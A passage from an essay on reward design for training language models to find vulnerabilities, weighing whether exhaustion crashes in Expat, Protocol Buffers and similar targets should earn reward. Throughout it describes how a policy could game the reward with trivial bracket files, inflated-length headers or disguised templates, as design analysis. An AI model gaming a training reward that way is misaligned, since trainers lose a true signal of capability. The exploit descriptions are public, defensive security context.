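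Java raises an error when the stack runs out, so the run produces no AddressSanitizer report, segmentation fault or abort. A crash oracle written for C programs would discard the run unless the harness turned uncaught Java errors into aborts. The advisory's categories include CWE-787, out-of-bounds write, although the described attack doesn't write out of bounds. A trainer who chose tasks by CWE number could mistake the stack exhaustion for a memory-safety bug.

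Corgea's *A potential Denial of Service issue in protobuf-java*, a security vendor's copy of the advisory for CVE-2021-22569, credits OSS-Fuzz with finding the vulnerability. A message of about 800 KB can keep the parser busy for several minutes by creating so many short-lived objects that the garbage collector repeatedly pauses the program. Assuming each message takes three minutes to parse, an attacker can keep one parser busy indefinitely by sending 4.4 KB per second, or 16 parsers by sending 71 KB per second.

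The table applies four rules to these five vulnerabilities, with an assumed memory limit of 2,048 MB and time limit of 25 seconds. The reruns in the last column raise both limits tenfold and use a 1 GiB stack.

| Vulnerability | Any crash, if three runs match | Exclusion by outcome | Patched build | 1 MiB cap and rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expat, recursion | Reward | Reward, unless the rule rejects stack exhaustion by name | Reward | Nothing |
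| Expat, memory | Reward, for a large enough file | Nothing | Reward, if an OOM counts as a crash | Nothing |
| Expat, infinite loop | Reward | Nothing | Nothing | Reward |
| Protocol Buffers, recursion | Reward | Nothing | Reward, if Java errors count | Probably nothing |
| Protocol Buffers, slow path | Reward | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, if it finishes in 250 seconds |

Xiaomi's rule requires the fault type and location to match, so it would reward finding any of the five bugs only if the trainer had chosen that bug as the target and its report included a fault type and location.

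### How many vulnerabilities are at stake

Timeouts, OOMs and stack exhaustion made up about a third of the reports that Ding and Le Goues studied, but only six of the 98 with a CVE entry. By that measure, excluding exhaustion misses 6 per cent of the recognised vulnerabilities. The true loss is probably higher, because few developers requested CVEs, and those who regarded exhaustion as harmless had little reason to.

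Other records suggest a larger number. GCVE's *Uncontrolled Recursion* lists 917 vulnerabilities under CWE-674 alone. One of the newest is an October 2026 flaw in ASM, a Java library for processing compiled code. A crafted class file can drive the library into unlimited recursion. The list gives a sense of scale, but it has no comparable figure for memory-safety bugs, so it can't be used to calculate a share.

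A trainer also loses less than these counts imply if other tools find the same bugs. Google's fuzzers found three of the five vulnerabilities above without a language model: Expat's memory flaw, its infinite loop and the slow path in Protocol Buffers. Human researchers found the two recursion flaws. Five hand-picked cases can't establish a rate, but they show that other methods can find bugs that earn no reward in training.

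### Exhaustion just before memory corruption

Excluding exhaustion also discards inputs that stop just short of a memory-safety bug.

A memory limit can end a run before the bug triggers. GitHub's article describes CVE-2022-40303, an integer overflow in the XML library libxml2 that needs more than 2 GB of input. With a 2,048 MB limit, a program that holds the document in memory would run out before the integer overflowed, and the oracle would report an OOM. A 1 MiB cap on file size would rule the bug out.

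A time limit can do the same. The PDF library Poppler used a 32-bit counter to track how many parts of the program still needed an object. An attacker who raised the counter $2^{32}$ times would return it to zero, and the program could then free memory it was still using. Kevin Backhouse of GitHub wrote a proof of concept that took 12 hours at about 100,000 increments per second. A 25-second limit would stop it 0.06 per cent of the way through. GitHub considers such a slow attack unrealistic, so this loss is small.

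Failed allocations take less time to test because fuzzers can make memory requests fail on purpose. GitHub recommends this technique, called fault injection, for reaching code that rarely runs. A trainer could apply it to inputs that ended in an OOM by rerunning each with AddressSanitizer set to return a null pointer instead of stopping. If the program then wrote to an address far from zero, the input would have revealed a memory-safety bug and could receive the full reward, while an ordinary null dereference would still receive nothing.

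Stack exhaustion can become memory corruption when a program skips the guard page. The security company Qualys (2017) explains that a guard page of a few kilobytes isn't enough to prevent this, because the processor raises a fault only if the program touches the page. Suppose the guard page is 4 KB and a program near the end of its stack calls a function with a 64 KB local array. The stack pointer moves 64 KB in one step, and the function's first write may land beyond the guard page, in memory used for something else.

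Compilers now offer an option that makes a program touch every page as its stack grows, so it can't skip the guard. Hanno Böck, a security researcher who discussed the flaw with Pipping before publication, thinks this option and changes to Linux and its C library protect current systems against such an attack through Expat (*expat vulnerability CVE-2024-8176 / impact of recursion stack overflow vulnerabilities*, 2025). He is unsure about systems built without the option and invites people who know more to check. Debian's *CVE-2024-8176* lists "exploitable memory corruption" as possible in some environments. Pipping calls denial of service the realistic impact but gives no guarantee.

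Horn (2016) found that a local user on some Ubuntu systems could make the Linux kernel recurse until its stack ran out. Kernel stacks were only 16 KB on 64-bit PCs and had no guard page, so the overflow ran into neighbouring data, and Horn used it to take full control of the machine. Horn asked the kernel's developers to add guard pages, which one of them had already started to do. The case is old, but it shows that the same recursion bug can be a nuisance in one environment and a memory-safety bug in another. Excluding exhaustion crashes is therefore riskier for kernels and small devices than for ordinary Linux programs.

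### Memory-safe languages

A policy that gets no reward for exhaustion can still find buffer overflows in C, but programs in Java, Python or Go have very few. If only memory errors are rewarded, all 16 attempts in nearly every group on a Java program will score zero, however good the model is, and those groups will contribute nothing to training.

The bugs that remain include serious ones, such as the recursion flaws that Trail of Bits found in five Java projects. The Protocol Buffers flaw also affected a Rust implementation and Google's Python one, because each supported the format's nested groups without limiting their depth on that code path. Rust's compiler doesn't prevent unbounded recursion.

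Shirai and colleagues report that under 10 per cent of the fuzzing bugs in Rust projects counted as vulnerabilities. That share may be low partly because Google classifies timeouts, OOMs and stack exhaustion outside its security group.

One counterargument is that a Java server can often catch an exhaustion error, drop one request and carry on, whereas a C server loses the process. Challande and Swain advise against relying on this, but they do not measure how often other parts of a server fail as a result.

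A trainer who excludes exhaustion in these languages therefore needs another source of reward. An oracle could check for injected commands or files opened outside a permitted directory, which are security failures in any language. Without such checks, the trainer would have to drop programs written in these languages or reward some exhaustion crashes.

### Maintainers and bounty programmes

Pipping writes that many vulnerability reward programmes exclude denial of service as a class, which is the same choice a trainer makes by excluding exhaustion. Pipping does not name the programmes. Pipping also asked for help from roughly 40 companies that used Expat in their products, but kept the expected impact secret until they signed a confidentiality agreement, to stop them dismissing it as "just" denial of service.

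A bounty programme has good reasons to exclude resource exhaustion. If it paid for any crash, people would submit bracket files, just as a policy rewarded for any crash would. Attackers can also take down many services with enough ordinary traffic, so fixing one slow parser may not make a service much harder to disrupt. GitHub's article notes that fuzzing timeouts are frequently false alarms.

Fixing these vulnerabilities also takes a lot of work. Expat's recursion flaw had three variants, and Pipping concluded that the only real remedy was to remove all the remaining recursion. People at several companies worked on this part-time for about ten months. Expat 2.7.3 then had to correct both the recursion fix, which had made the parser accept some malformed documents, and the memory fix, which had caused problems on some types of processor.

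OSS-Fuzz generally ranks timeouts and OOMs last, but according to its guidance, severity depends on each project's threat model, and some timing problems have severe security implications.

Other maintainers treat availability bugs as security bugs. Google requested a CVE for the recursion flaw in Protocol Buffers, rated it High and released fixes for five packages. Pipping has assigned CVEs to bugs that exhaust time, memory or stack, and made each fix a main reason for a new release. Both projects are libraries, and their developers can't know whether a program that uses them is a phone app or a payment server, so they have reason to assume the worst. But a company running a bounty programme knows its own servers and can judge whether one crashed worker matters.

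These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a maintainer can fix a bug that a bounty programme would not pay outsiders to report. Pipping could decline to pay for bracket files and still repair the parser. A trainer can likewise exclude exhaustion from the reward and still send the discarded files to developers.

### Searching for exhaustion on purpose

Some fuzzers look for exhaustion directly by measuring how much of a resource each input uses, instead of waiting for the program to hit a limit. SlowFuzz (2017) keeps an altered input if it makes the program do more work than earlier ones. A file that takes two million steps is more promising than one that takes a million, even if both finish at once. PerfFuzz (2018) records the highest count separately for each part of the code, so that one busy loop doesn't hide another. MemLock (2020) applies the idea to memory, including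 heap use and the depth of nested calls.

A graded measure of resource use helps because a limit gives no signal until a run reaches it. Suppose an input of fixed length takes 100 times longer to process when every character is invalid than when none is. A fuzzer that counts steps can keep each input that raises the count slightly and mutate it further.

More recent work has improved the inputs that fuzzers generate. Expat 2.7.0, released in 2025, added the fuzzer that found the project's infinite loop in 2026. Project Zero's Mark Brand helped build this fuzzer, which assembles inputs from structured pieces instead of altering raw bytes, so fewer of its documents fail the first syntax check. GitHub's article proposes "value coverage", which rewards a fuzzer for reaching new ranges of a chosen variable. Its example is a web server that divides by zero when a padding field equals 4,312, a value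 that had not come up in 1,910 runs of the faulty function. Applied to a length field, the same method would lead a fuzzer towards very large allocations.

Language models have also helped find bugs in Expat, though not exhaustion bugs. Pipping credits AI tools with helping to find two null-pointer dereferences that the project fixed in 2026, while ClusterFuzz found the infinite loop. Three bugs are too few to show that models overlook exhaustion.

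A model could make good use of a graded measure because it can read code. It might notice a loop inside a loop and write a small program that generates inputs of any chosen length. The oracle would then count the steps $T$ for lengths $n$ and $2n$ and compute

$$k = \log_2 \frac{T(2n)}{T(n)}.$$

The exponent $k$ is 1 when work grows in proportion to input length. The quadratic parser takes 50 million steps on 10,000 bytes and 200 million on 20,000, so its $k$ is 2. If the reward required a $k$ well above 1, the model could not earn it with a slow machine or a big file and would have to find an inefficient algorithm. Like the reruns with higher limits, this reward would miss Expat's recursion flaw, where resource use grows in proportion to input length.

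### Paying for amplification

Instead of counting crashes, a trainer could pay for amplification, measured on a build without sanitizers. The uninstrumented build removes crashes that exist only because AddressSanitizer enlarges stack frames and slows the program. Expat's limits could serve as the threshold: no reward unless the program uses more than 64 MiB and more than 100 times the size of the input. Here is how that rule would treat some of the inputs discussed so far, if the oracle counted heap and stack alike:

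| Input | Size | Memory or stack used | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 50 million numbers | 100 MB | 2 GB | 20 | Nothing |
| Expat's memory flaw | 250 KiB | 800 MiB | 3,300 | Reward |
| All-white picture, 30,000 pixels wide and high | about 110 KB | 3.6 GB | 32,000 | Reward |
| Header with an inflated length | 12 bytes | 4 GB | 333 million | Reward |
| Brackets that fill an 8 MiB stack | 33 KB | 8 MiB | 256 | Nothing: under 64 MiB |
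| Expat's recursion flaw | 690 KB | 8 MiB | 12 | Nothing |

The rule recovers Expat's memory flaw and rejects the bulky list of numbers, but the white picture is a problem. It is a valid file, yet when stored at one bit per pixel and compressed a thousandfold, it expands far more than the malicious XML did. Expat's limit suits XML but not images, so each format would need its own limit.

A threshold on the ratio works worst for recursion flaws. The bracket file has a ratio 20 times higher than Expat's recursion flaw, so any threshold that accepted the flaw would also accept the brackets. A trainer could instead reward the model whenever the ordinary build ran out of stack, but the model could still earn the reward by writing 100,000 brackets instead of 20,000.

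The 12-byte header also brings back the easy reward. Measuring the memory a program touches, rather than what it requests, removes cases where it requests 4 GB and never uses it. But the model still earns a reward for changing four bytes if the program fills the buffer with zeros. Giving larger rewards for higher ratios would make this worse, since the header's ratio is 100,000 times that of the Expat document.

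Amplification measures harm to the program, but a reward is degenerate because the input took little skill to produce. A trainer could address skill directly by running standard templates (nested brackets, inflated lengths, nested entities, zero-length chunks) against every target before training. The model would then earn a reward for exhaustion only where no template had already caused it.

In the illustrative model used earlier, exhaustion attempts succeeded 60 per cent of the time and memory-safety attempts 5 per cent. If removing the templates' successes cut the first figure to 4 per cent, the initial push towards exhaustion, even at full reward, would be

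$$0.2 \times 0.8 \times (0.04 - 0.05) = -0.0016.$$

The policy would drift very slowly away from exhaustion. At 6 per cent, it would drift towards exhaustion just as slowly, but by then causing an exhaustion crash would at least require some knowledge of the target.

This would give up some real vulnerabilities, including the one in Protocol Buffers that five million copies of a single byte can trigger. But the templates would have found that one before training began, so a language model isn't needed to find it. Expat's entity chain is a better test, because a template list with only the usual branching entities would miss it. A model that worked out the chain from the code would be rewarded.

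A model could still disguise a template. If plain brackets are on the list, it might alternate brackets and braces to overflow the same parser by a slightly different path. The trainer could prevent this by withholding reward for all stack exhaustion in any target where a template had already exhausted the stack. But then finding a second, unrelated recursion bug in the same program would earn no reward until somebody fixed the first.
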